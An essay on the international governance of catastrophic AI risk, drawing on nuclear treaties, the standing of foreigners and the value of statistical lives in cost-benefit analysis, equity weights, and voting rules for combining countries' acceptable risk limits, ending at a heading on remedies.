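Nine states have nuclear weapons, which are the closest example of a few countries exposing all the others to catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Most of the deaths would be in countries that took no part in the war.

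In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with one against and one abstaining. Members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and they must help people in their territory harmed by past use or testing. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and had 74 members by late 2025, including Mexico, South Africa, Indonesia, Austria and New Zealand. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. Japan, the only country to have been attacked with nuclear weapons, has also stayed out, because it relies on American nuclear protection.

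The treaty has not eliminated any warheads. As soon as the conference adopted it, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to ever join. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since then. Supporters argue that the treaty has increased the stigma around nuclear weapons and encouraged some banks and pension funds to stop investing in the companies that make them.

If only non-frontier countries joined a ban on dangerous AI, its effects would probably be similarly modest at first. It might also attract fewer members. Most countries that benefit from nuclear weapons through an alliance refused to ban them, and far more countries expect to benefit from AI.

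The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands. In 2014, the small Pacific state filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, arguing that they had broken the duty to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six agreed to be sued.

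The court dismissed the three remaining cases in 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It said no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands applied, because the country had not made its opposition to each state's conduct clear enough beforehand. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president broke the tie. Britain then narrowed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude most future claims about nuclear weapons. American courts rejected the Marshall Islands' separate lawsuit against the United States.

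A country that wanted to sue over AI at the International Court of Justice could establish that a dispute exists by sending formal objections first. It would still need the defendant's consent, because neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction. The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without their agreement, as it did on nuclear weapons and on climate change, where the court's 2025 opinion confirmed a duty to prevent significant harm. An opinion on AI would not bind the frontier countries, but it could settle whether the 2001 articles exclude software because they cover only physical consequences.

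### What poorer countries demanded in 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said there that AI was too consequential to be shaped by a few, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The *Joint statement* (2026) from two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further and called for the global South to lead.

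By September, 128 delegations were raising AI at the General Assembly, compared with five just four years earlier. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) quotes DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, who told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She objected to these countries receiving standards they had not properly helped to write. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules, and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired the General Assembly debate, asked who bears AI's risks and who is accountable when it does harm.

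Most of these speakers wanted a part in writing general rules, along with money, skills and technology. That is different from a say in how much extinction risk a company in California may take. Liberia's ambassador came closer to asking for such a say. The News International reported that he argued the Security Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence, but also warned against over-regulation. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions.

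Finland and Norway, both rich countries, made the most specific proposal about frontier models. They called for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and work towards a possible international institution. Norway's government said 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch.

### The case for leaving the rules to each state

The United States rejects the idea that other countries should help govern its AI. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington would "totally reject" international efforts at centralised control, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He said much the same a year later. Shang and Tan reported that Russia also wants each state to decide its own controls over AI, and wants any international talks to be held between governments and based on consensus. India's foreign minister,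 S. Jaishankar, defended every nation's right to develop its own models according to its priorities.

There are good reasons to be wary of global control. UN negotiations are slow, and a worldwide regulator could give repressive governments influence over what people elsewhere may build or read. It could also protect the countries that now lead in AI by making it harder for others, such as India, to catch up. Requiring consensus lets any country block a rule, which protects small countries from bad rules but also allows the United States or China to stop good ones.

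National control is much easier to defend for matters that stay within a country, such as how its schools use chatbots. The preamble to the 2001 articles recognises a state's sovereignty over its resources, but adds that its freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". India's claim is compatible with this, because India could build its own models and still owe its neighbours an assessment and a warning if the models became dangerous.

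China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position from the United States, warning the Council against "digital hegemony" and calling for public oversight of technology companies. China gives up relatively little by supporting shared governance while American companies own most of the world's computing power. It would give up more if other countries asked it to delay one of its own training runs.

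## Whether foreign lives count, and how much, in cost-benefit analysis

A government could count foreign deaths in its decisions without consulting anyone abroad. Officials often use cost-benefit analysis, in which they express a rule's good and bad effects in money and compare the totals. They first have to decide whose gains and losses to include. In 1986 the policy researchers Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae called this the issue of *standing*, borrowing the courts' word for the right to bring a case. A Kenyan with standing in an American analysis would still have no vote on American policy, but the analysis would include the Kenyan's death among the costs.

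American governments have argued most openly about whether to count effects on foreigners when setting climate policy, because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Texas does damage in every country.

### The American dispute over carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. Economists run a model of the future twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions. They put a dollar value on the lost crops, flooded buildings and deaths that the extra warming causes, and discount later damage. If a rule cuts emissions for less than this cost per tonne, its climate benefits alone justify it.

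In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency in charge of fuel economy standards had been wrong to leave out the damage from carbon emissions. According to GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, agencies then used estimates from $0 to $159 per ton and disagreed about whether to count damage abroad. In 2010, a working group under President Obama set common estimates that included damage worldwide. The group reasoned that emissions from any country do damage everywhere and that the United States could not solve the problem alone. It also found few reliable estimates for single countries.

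| Administration | Damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 | Discount rate | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | $50 | 3% | Everyone's |
| Trump, first term | $7 | 3% | Americans' |
| Trump, first term | about $1 | 7% | Americans' |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | 3% | Everyone's |
| Biden, 2023 | $190 | 2% | Everyone's |
| Trump, second term | No official figure | – | Americans', unless a law requires more |

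The $50 and $7 figures come from the same models and discount rate, so removing foreigners' standing alone cut the figure by six sevenths. The higher discount rate then cut it by about the same proportion, to the $1 at the bottom of the range that S&P Global (2021) reported. The later rise from $51 to $190, the value in *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, came from the newer models and lower discount rate that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used. Standing did not affect this rise, because both figures count the whole world.

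Whether foreign lives count also depends on Circular A-4, the White House's general instructions for cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 version told agencies to focus on American citizens and residents and to report any effects abroad separately. The 2023 version in some cases let agencies include effects on foreigners living abroad, normally alongside a separate analysis for Americans (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). It took effect for new proposals in March 2024, and the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in February 2025.

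The administration went further that May in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). It expected that agencies would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions, and told them to consider only domestic effects unless a law demanded more. It also told agencies not to convert the damage into dollars even where courts require them to measure emissions, because it considered the uncertainties too great. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped introduce the measure, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. In September 2026 the EPA repealed its limits on power plants' greenhouse gases (Law360, *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*), which leaves fewer climate rules to analyse.

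Foreigners have therefore gained or lost standing with every change of president since 2017. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Jonathan Masur regard whether to count them as a question of policy rather than economic method, and Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) endorses that view. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, likewise treat the social cost of carbon as partly a question of ethics. If an American agency proposed a rule on frontier AI under the 2003 Circular, it could report deaths in Kenya separately, but they would not change the main total.

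A domestic figure can still be large. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) compared studies of how warming affects American GDP, which imply damage to Americans of $10 to $65 from each tonne emitted in 2030. Adding deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke raised the range to $46–$99. The Obama administration's figure for the whole world in 2030 was $60, although part of the difference comes from discounting. The new estimates also leave out most of the ways that damage abroad could reach Americans, such as broken supply chains, wars and migration. Defenders of national self-interest can take some encouragement from this, but the EPA's global figure for 2030 is $230, so a wide gap between domestic and global damage probably remains.

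### Duty to citizens and reciprocity with other countries

People who favor counting only Americans argue that the government's job is to serve the voters and taxpayers who elect and fund it, and that Congress wrote laws such as the Clean Air Act mainly to protect people in the United States. In 2022 a federal court in Louisiana ruled on these grounds against the Biden administration's focus on global damage, though an appeals court soon suspended the ruling. An opinion piece in The Hill proposed that agencies report both the domestic and the global figure, which would at least show readers how much the choice changes the estimate.

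Loyalty to citizens is a better reason for refusing to help foreigners than for harming them. Few people think the American government should spend as much on a school in Nairobi as on one in Ohio. Parents are right to put their own children first, but that doesn't entitle them to dump waste in a neighbour's garden. An analysis that gives foreigners no standing treats limits on carbon or dangerous AI as foreign aid, when those limits stop Americans from harming others.

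American practice is also inconsistent. OIRA, the White House's regulatory office, pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* that agencies have long counted the costs of regulation to foreign shareholders. Under this practice, agencies fully count a German investor's lost dividends but not flood damage to the same investor's house.

The office also argued that other countries may respond to what the United States does, a reciprocity argument that appeals to American interests. Suppose avoiding a tonne of American emissions costs $30. If no other country responds, Americans lose by paying for it, because the tonne would have done them only $7 of damage. If other countries cut five tonnes in return, the six tonnes together spare Americans $42 of damage, and they come out ahead. Using the full global figure of $50 serves American interests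 if each tonne the United States cuts leads other countries to cut about six. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so that would happen if other countries matched its cuts in percentage terms.

*Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft 2023 Circular, accepted that counting global benefits could make international agreements more likely, but warned that negotiation and compliance are uncertain. It recommended that the main analysis cover only Americans. A government can also protect people abroad on the condition that their country reciprocates. Section 115 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA act against pollution that endangers people in another country, but only if that country gives the United States essentially the same rights.

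The reciprocity argument covers fewer people for AI than for climate change. China could respond to American restraint by slowing its own companies, so Washington has a selfish reason to count Chinese lives. Kenya has no frontier project to slow down, so reciprocity gives Washington little reason to count Kenyan lives unless Kenya can offer something else. The case for counting most foreign lives therefore depends on the duty not to harm people.

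### Why a poorer person's life gets a lower value

Foreigners who have standing may still count for much less than Americans. The value of a statistical life (VSL) depends on how much people can pay for safety, so it is lower in poor countries. Most countries lack good studies of their own, so researchers usually adjust the American value for income:

VSL abroad = American VSL × (income abroad ÷ American income)^ε

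The exponent ε (epsilon) is the income elasticity of VSL, roughly the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated it in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) at between 0.5 and 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. They recommended using 1, which gave average VSLs of $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. Lisa Robinson, James Hammitt and Lucy O'Keeffe (2019) suggested that analysts also try 1.5 for poorer countries, where people have little left to spend on safety after buying food. The OECD has used 0.8. With an American VSL of $10 million, the choice matters a good deal:

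| Elasticity | VSL at a tenth of American income | VSL at a hundredth of American income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $1.6 million | $250,000 |
| 1 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 1.5 | $320,000 | $10,000 |

The EPA used an elasticity of 1 in its 2023 estimates. Its global figure of $190 included harm to people in every country, but it put a far lower value on a death in Malawi than on one in Maine. Government delegates from poorer countries had protested against similar valuations in the 1995 report from the UN's climate science panel. One chapter drew on estimates that valued a death in a rich country at about fifteen times a death in a poor one.

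A lower VSL makes sense when a poor country is dividing one budget between safety and its people's other needs. If Bangladesh pays for crash barriers out of its own taxes, applying an American VSL could lead it to spend more on road safety, and less on food and schools, than its people want. This reasoning fails when a rich country collects the gains from a technology and poor countries share the danger, because nobody in the poor countries is trading their own safety for something they want more.

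The amount people would demand before accepting a new danger may be a better measure in that case. Economists call this willingness to accept, and income doesn't cap it as it caps what people can pay. The 2023 Circular gave agencies more guidance on this measure, according to Febrizio and colleagues. Using it assumes that people start with a right to be safe and that whoever endangers them must buy that right.

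### How equity weights work

Another remedy is to multiply each person's gains and losses by an equity weight:

weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^η

The exponent η (eta) is the same quantity as risk aversion (γ) in Jones's model, but differs from the η in his formula for safety spending. With an exponent of 1, a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the reference income. The 2023 Circular recommended an exponent of 1.4, which makes it matter 25 times as much. Agencies could choose whether to use weights, but those that did also had to publish unweighted results.

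These weights greatly affect climate estimates. *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon*, which applied the Circular's approach, found that income weights would raise the social cost of carbon eightfold, because so much of the damage falls on the global poor. An undergraduate essay, Shimberg's *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), got only about double the EPA's proposed figure. Germany's environment agency has used equity weights in its own estimates.

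Inequality can also affect the discount rate. Economists usually discount future damage partly because they expect future people to be richer. Van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom (2023), in *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty*, point out that average income can grow while many people get no richer. Economists should discount future damage to those people less than they would if everyone's income grew at the average rate.

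### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a programme to build a more capable AI system carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. One billion people live in a rich country, where each earns $50,000 and has a VSL of $10 million. The other seven billion live in poor countries, where each earns $5,000 and has a VSL of $1 million.

The risk amounts to 10 million expected deaths in the rich country and 70 million in the poor ones. At each group's own VSL, the expected losses are $100 trillion and $70 trillion. The weights in the table use the rich country's income as the reference, so everyone there has a weight of 1.

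| Method | Weight on poor people's losses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Count the rich country only | 0 | $100 trillion |
| Count everyone, unweighted | 1 | $170 trillion |
| Weights with a power of 1 | 10 | $800 trillion |
| Weights with a power of 1.4 | 25.1 | about $1,860 trillion |
| Weights with a power of 1.5 | 31.6 | about $2,300 trillion |

Giving foreigners standing raises the estimated loss by only 70%, even though they are seven eighths of the people who might die, because each of their lives is assigned a lower value than an American's. Valuing their lives equally would raise the estimate much more. If an American government counted everyone in the world but kept the lower values, its estimate would be little more than a fifth of what equal values would give.

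A power of 1 has the same effect here as using one VSL for everybody. The poor earn a tenth as much and have a tenth of the VSL, so a weight of ten raises the value of each of their lives to $10 million. The total is 80 million deaths at $10 million each.

This works only because VSL in the example rises in proportion to income. If its income elasticity were 1.5, a poor person's VSL would be about $316,000, and a weight of ten would raise it to only $3.2 million. The weights would need a power of 1.5 to make the two lives equal in value. In general, weights equalise the value of lives when their power equals the income elasticity of VSL.

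With the VSLs in the example, a power of 1.5 makes a poor person's death count as $31.6 million, about three times as much as a rich person's. That is hard to defend, since both people lose everything and the rich person probably had the more comfortable life. The result arises because the power of the weights is inconsistent with the income elasticity of VSL in the example. If everyone's well-being depended on consumption in the same way, that elasticity would have to be slightly higher than the power. In Jones's model, where a year of American life is worth six times yearly consumption, a power of 1.5 implies an elasticity of about 1.67 at American incomes.

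The $2,300 trillion figure is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate. The Circular's power of 1.4 creates the same problem in any analysis that makes VSL proportional to income, because the death of someone with one-fiftieth of an American's income would count almost five times as much as an American's death.

### How the choice of reference income can mislead

The $800 trillion is in rich people's dollars. If the reference is the poor countries' income of $5,000, poor people have a weight of 1 and rich people a weight of 0.1. Each life is then worth $1 million, and the total falls to $80 trillion, which is less than the loss to the rich country alone in ordinary dollars. If the reference is the world's average income of $10,625, each life is worth $2.125 million and the total is $170 trillion, the same as with no weights.

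All of these totals are valid, because the reference income only changes the unit of measurement. Whichever reference income the analyst chooses, a programme that benefits only rich people would need to bring them $800 trillion in ordinary dollars to offset the risk. With the poor countries' income as the reference, that gain has a weighted value of $80 trillion, equal to the loss.

Mixing units can make a comparison misleading. Suppose the programme would bring rich people $100 trillion. A company could compare this with the $80 trillion loss and declare the programme worthwhile, but after proper weighting the gain is only $10 trillion, an eighth of the loss. A campaigner could make the opposite mistake by comparing the $800 trillion loss with unweighted gains to poor people. To guard against both mistakes, the 2023 Circular required agencies that used weights to apply them to every cost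 and benefit.

*Equity is more important for the social cost of methane*, by Errickson, Keller and colleagues, shows the same effect. Its equity-weighted cost for a tonne of methane is $8,290 with the United States as the reference region and $134 with sub-Saharan Africa as the reference region, although the gas does the same damage in both cases. Each figure suits decisions about spending the money of people in its reference region.

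### Weights when poor people gain

Equity weights raise the value of poor people's gains as well as their losses. Suppose the programme in the example would bring $80,000 to each person in the rich country and $11,000 to each person in the poor countries. A rich person values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 and a poor person values it at $10,000, so the rich would refuse the programme and the poor would accept it.

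| Method | Total gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rich country only | $80 trillion | $100 trillion | Refuse |
| Count everyone, unweighted | $157 trillion | $170 trillion | Refuse |
| Weights with a power of 1 | $850 trillion | $800 trillion | Go ahead |

The weights reverse the decision because they give more influence to the group that gains on balance. Governments that want faster AI development to help their poor could cite equity weights in support. The weights would also raise the cost of any pause that delayed cheap medicines or better harvests. But if poor people gained only $1,000 each, the weighted gain would be $150 trillion against a loss of $800 trillion, and the weights would count heavily against the programme.

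National averages can make these results misleading. A weight based on Nigeria's average income would treat a bank executive in Lagos as poor, and early gains from AI may go mostly to professionals. Weights for narrower income groups are more informative, as the 2023 Circular noted, but forecasts of AI's effects are seldom detailed enough for analysts to use them.

Some economists reject weights altogether. They argue that analysts should find the policy with the largest total gain and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which can usually help the poor at a lower cost. This is reasonable within a country with a working tax system. But no government can tax American AI companies on behalf of everyone in Malawi, so a policy that increases the world's total wealth may leave Malawians with only the risk.

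### Whether VSL fits extinction

Economists estimate VSL mostly from small risks, such as the extra pay that workers get for jobs with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death. Multiplying up from there becomes unreliable as the risk grows. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, suppose that someone's consumption would otherwise stay level for life:

| Immediate risk of death | Simple multiplication | Share of consumption they would give up to avoid it | Extra consumption they would need to accept it |
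|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 47% | No amount is enough |

At a 1% risk of death, multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives roughly what people would pay to avoid it and what they would demand to accept it. At 10%, people would pay much less than this calculation suggests, because each further sacrifice hurts more, and they would demand much more to accept the risk. Above about 14%, no increase in wealth could compensate them. Calculations that support large safety budgets based on a 1% risk are therefore more reliable than any that apply the same VSL to Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%.

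VSL also measures the wrong kind of loss, even for small risks. A miner who takes a dangerous job expects their children, their town and everyone else to carry on if they die. The miner's wage doesn't show what they would pay to prevent all of these from disappearing at once. Many people would presumably pay more for that than for their own safety alone, so VSL is probably an underestimate. It can't value a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive either, since workers aren't paid extra to accept that risk.

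Whether to count future people is a harder question than whether to count foreigners. The EPA's climate models count damage through 2300, most of it to people who are not yet born. Those people will exist whether or not the government acts, and they will be worse off if it doesn't. If humanity went extinct, however, future people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who never lives has lost anything. Counting them can easily make the estimated loss many times larger than counting only the living.

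The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, under some assumptions about unlikely disasters, the expected loss has no upper limit unless the analyst puts a finite value on civilisation as a whole. That value can then decide the result, and no market or survey can supply it.

Extinction also removes the usual justification for adding up unweighted dollars, which is that the winners from a good policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. The winners could instead pay people around the world in advance to accept the risk, but in the example the rich country would have to pay at least $10,000 to each person in the poor countries, or $70 trillion in all, which is well over a year of its entire income.

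## How countries' different risk limits could be combined

Governments that gave every person in the world equal weight would all arrive at the same risk limit. Real governments mostly serve their own people, so their limits differ. But an AI project that could kill everyone exposes every country if it goes ahead. Even if governments knew one another's limits and agreed on how large the risk was, they would still need a rule for combining those limits into one.

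The example below divides the world into three invented groups instead of two. It keeps the earlier assumptions and the formula from Jones with risk aversion of 2. In that formula, lifetime welfare per person is 350 − 1/(0.02 + growth rate), which equals 325 without AI.

| Group | Share of people | Growth with AI | Welfare if AI works | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier countries | 21% | 10% | 341.7 | 4.9% |
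| Countries with modest gains | 20% | 3% | 330 | 1.5% |
| Countries with no gain | 59% | 2% | 325 | 0 |

Five simple rules give very different limits:

| Rule | Working | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier countries decide | Their own cutoff | 4.9% |
| Maximise total welfare | Average is 0.21 × 341.7 + 0.20 × 330 + 0.59 × 325 = 329.5, and 1 − 325/329.5 | 1.4% |
| Average the cutoffs by population | 0.21 × 4.9% + 0.20 × 1.5% + 0.59 × 0 | 1.3% |
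| Follow the median person | 59% of people have a cutoff of 0 | 0 |
| Require unanimity | The lowest cutoff | 0 |

No AI project is perfectly safe, so a limit of zero amounts to a ban. That limit depends on the assumption that most of the world gains nothing from AI. If AI raises growth in the last group from 2% to just 2.5%, welfare there reaches 350 − 1/0.045 = 327.8 and the group's cutoff rises to about 0.8%. The median and unanimity rules then allow a risk of about 0.8%, and the total-welfare rule allows 1.9%.

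This gives the countries room to bargain. At a risk of 0.5%, the countries with no gain would refuse, while expected welfare in the frontier countries would rise from 325 to 340. The frontier countries could pay the others enough to put them on the 2.5% path. Even if paid in cash, this would cost at most about 7% of the frontier countries' income in any year, and they would keep nearly all of their gain. Compensating the others for larger risks would cost much more. The last group would need growth of 2.6% to accept a 1% risk and 4.7% to accept a 3% risk.

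The weak point of such a deal is that the other countries accept the risk when the project starts, but most of the payments fall due after it has succeeded, when the frontier countries no longer need anyone's consent. The other countries would be safer if they were paid in advance.

### What each rule assumes and who could abuse it

Letting frontier countries decide assumes that being able to build something gives a country the right to risk other people's lives on it. It also rewards the wrong behaviour, because another country can get a say only by starting its own frontier project.

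To maximise total welfare, somebody has to compare well-being across countries and check each government's forecast of its gains, which a frontier government could exaggerate. If it claimed that AI would bring its people infinite wealth, the limit would rise only from 1.4% to 1.9%, because welfare in this model has a ceiling. But if it claimed that AI would halve their death rate, on top of 10% growth, the limit would rise to about 8%.

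Averaging the cutoffs is much easier to abuse. If the frontier countries reported a cutoff of 22% instead of the 4.9% they want, the average would be 4.9%. The countries at zero could not offset this, because no cutoff can be lower than zero.

Exaggerating doesn't help a country under the median rule, because a country above the median cannot move it by reporting a higher number. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that nobody benefits from misreporting under rules of this kind when everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. However, the median ignores how much each side stands to gain or lose, and it can jump when one large country changes groups. India has about 18% of the world's people. If it moved from the group with no gain to the group with modest gains, the no-gain group would fall to 41% and the median limit would rise from 0 to 1.5%.

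A median of states would give that power to small countries instead. A two-thirds majority of UN members can represent as little as about 8% of the world's people, and rich countries could win over small governments with aid. Unanimity protects even the smallest state, but it rewards bluffing, since a government willing to accept a 0.8% risk could claim to accept none and wait for a better offer.

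### What happens when countries cannot agree

The limits above assume that a project needs permission. At present, a company can generally build a more capable system unless its government stops it. If countries had to agree unanimously on a ban, any frontier country could block a ban on a project with a risk of up to 4.9%. Any rule that requires more than a simple majority favours whatever happens without a vote, so the default can matter more than the voting threshold.

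The economist Martin Weitzman built this asymmetry into a voting rule for geoengineering, in which a country cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might cost only about $8 billion a year, so one threatened country could do it for everybody. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this a "free-driver" problem because the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for the world. In his model, the best rule requires a supermajority to increase the cooling and lets a minority reduce it. If too much cooling does three times as much harm as too little, an increase needs three quarters of the votes.

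A three-quarters rule for AI would set the limit at zero in the three-group example, because only 41% of people live in countries that would accept any risk. Weitzman's result rests on strong assumptions, and he calls the paper exploratory. AI also differs from geoengineering because few countries can afford a frontier project. An agreement on AI would therefore have fewer countries to restrain, but those countries would give up far more by stopping.

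### Double majorities in existing bodies

Some international bodies require separate majorities of two groups that might otherwise outvote or ignore each other. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, has a council of 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed ones, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Under its rules (GEF, 2024), the council first seeks consensus. If that fails, any member can demand a vote, and a decision needs support both from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60% of the money.

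Small states have equal weight in the first count and big donors dominate the second, so either side can block the other. An AI body might count computing power instead of money. The United States hosts most computing power, so it could block any decision alone. The GEF's procedure would also be slow for AI. Members normally receive a written motion at one meeting and formally vote on it at the next, and the council has only two regular meetings a year.

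The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a voting rule for changing how quickly countries must cut production and consumption. The text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry, requires the parties to seek consensus first and lets them vote, by a two-thirds majority, only as a last resort. Originally, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users great power. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries that used little of the chemicals and of all other parties. It also gave those developing countries ten more years to comply and a fund to help pay for compliance.

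These decisions bind all parties, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, so a country that loses the vote must still comply. Binding decisions would be valuable in an AI treaty, but the two-group rule wouldn't fit one well. The United States and China are the only frontier countries, so a majority of that group would require both, and each would have a veto.

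Most European Union decisions need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note. If an AI project needed the support of 65% of the world's people, the risk limit in the original example would again be zero. It would be 0.8% if the poorest gainers got their extra half-point of growth.

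In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote and most resolutions are only recommendations. The Assembly has adopted AI resolutions without a vote, although Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus opposed several of them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that two rival groups of supporters then formed. The United States and Morocco lead a group of around 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead a group of around 80. Countries voting on risk limits might therefore be influenced more by these alliances than by their expected gains.

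### Proposals for an AI body

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, has the most detailed voting plan. It proposes that a group of democracies build AGI together and ban frontier training elsewhere. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15%. Other countries could buy in later. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including whether to release a model, would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

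A two-thirds vote would also set the project's safety policy, which is the closest the plan comes to a vote on acceptable risk. In the three-group example, if the other founders all had a cutoff of 1.5%, they could hold the United States to that figure. They would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project.

The nine founding countries have only about 9% of the world's people. Countries that stayed outside but followed the training limits would get a share of the profits and cheap access to some models, but no influence over decisions. Forethought concedes that the arrangement is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible check on one country's control.

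*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, a campaign proposal, would start with an assembly whose votes depend on population and GDP. The United States and China together have 21% of the world's people and a little over 40% of its GDP, so weighting population and GDP equally would give them just under a third of the votes. China's proposal is less specific. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) found in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that the planned organisation would be open to any state, but that China had not yet defined who would make decisions or pay for it.

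*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers letting states vote on rules built into AI chips, which would enforce them automatically. If a change needed 67 of 100 votes, a state with 34 could block it. A major state with fewer votes would have to worry that others might slow down the chips it relies on or force it to share its technology. But a supermajority could use that same power to stop one state from becoming dangerously dominant.

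None of these bodies could measure a 1.4% risk directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting the computation used to train a model, and inspectors can check this by tracking chips. Countries would still have to agree on how much danger a given amount of computation brings, and revise that estimate as training methods improve.

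### Disagreement about how large the risk is

Two countries can oppose the same project for different reasons. Suppose Kenya would accept a 1.5% risk but thinks the project carries 3%, while Brazil thinks the risk is only 0.1% but expects to gain nothing. Better safety tests might change Kenya's mind, but Brazil would need a share of the benefits.

Combining the two questions in one vote hides this difference and makes cheating easy. A frontier government could accept a 1.4% limit, estimate the risk from its own project at 0.01%, and carry on as before. A limit restrains a country only if someone else estimates the risk. Governments could vote on the limit and leave the estimate to an independent panel, which might take the median of its members' figures. But governments would then argue over who sat on the panel, and the UN's existing scientific panel has declined to give a number.

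The limit also has to cover repeated decisions. Ten separate projects that each carried a 1.4% risk would together carry a risk of about 13%. Jones's cutoffs apply to a single choice, so an agreement would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each project.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone because any one of them can go ahead alone.

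In the model, the curse arises even though every actor wants what is best for the group, because each makes a random error in judging a project's value. If the project is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error, a single actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

The same reasoning can separate the effect of mistaken estimates from the effect of different limits. Suppose a project's true risk is 10%, and five builders estimate it independently. About two thirds of their estimates fall within a factor of four of the true risk. The table shows the chance that the project goes ahead anyway.

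| Who decides | If every builder's limit is 4.9% | If every builder's limit is 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| One builder alone | 30% | 8% |
| Any one of five | 84% | 33% |
| A majority of five | 17% | 0.4% |

With a 4.9% limit, requiring a majority vote cuts the danger from 84% to 17%. Lowering the limit to 1.4% while leaving each builder free to act cuts it only to 33%. So on these assumptions, frontier countries could reduce the risk to everyone else more by voting among themselves than by each adopting a global planner's limit and acting alone. Voting would help less if the builders made the same mistakes, as they might if they relied on similar tests.

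Giving every country a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic country then decides. Suppose a project carries a 0.1% risk and every country would accept up to 0.8%. With the same spread of errors, each country has about a 7% chance of wrongly objecting, but among 193 countries at least one will almost certainly object. This is another reason to require a large majority rather than unanimity.

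### Remedies and their limits

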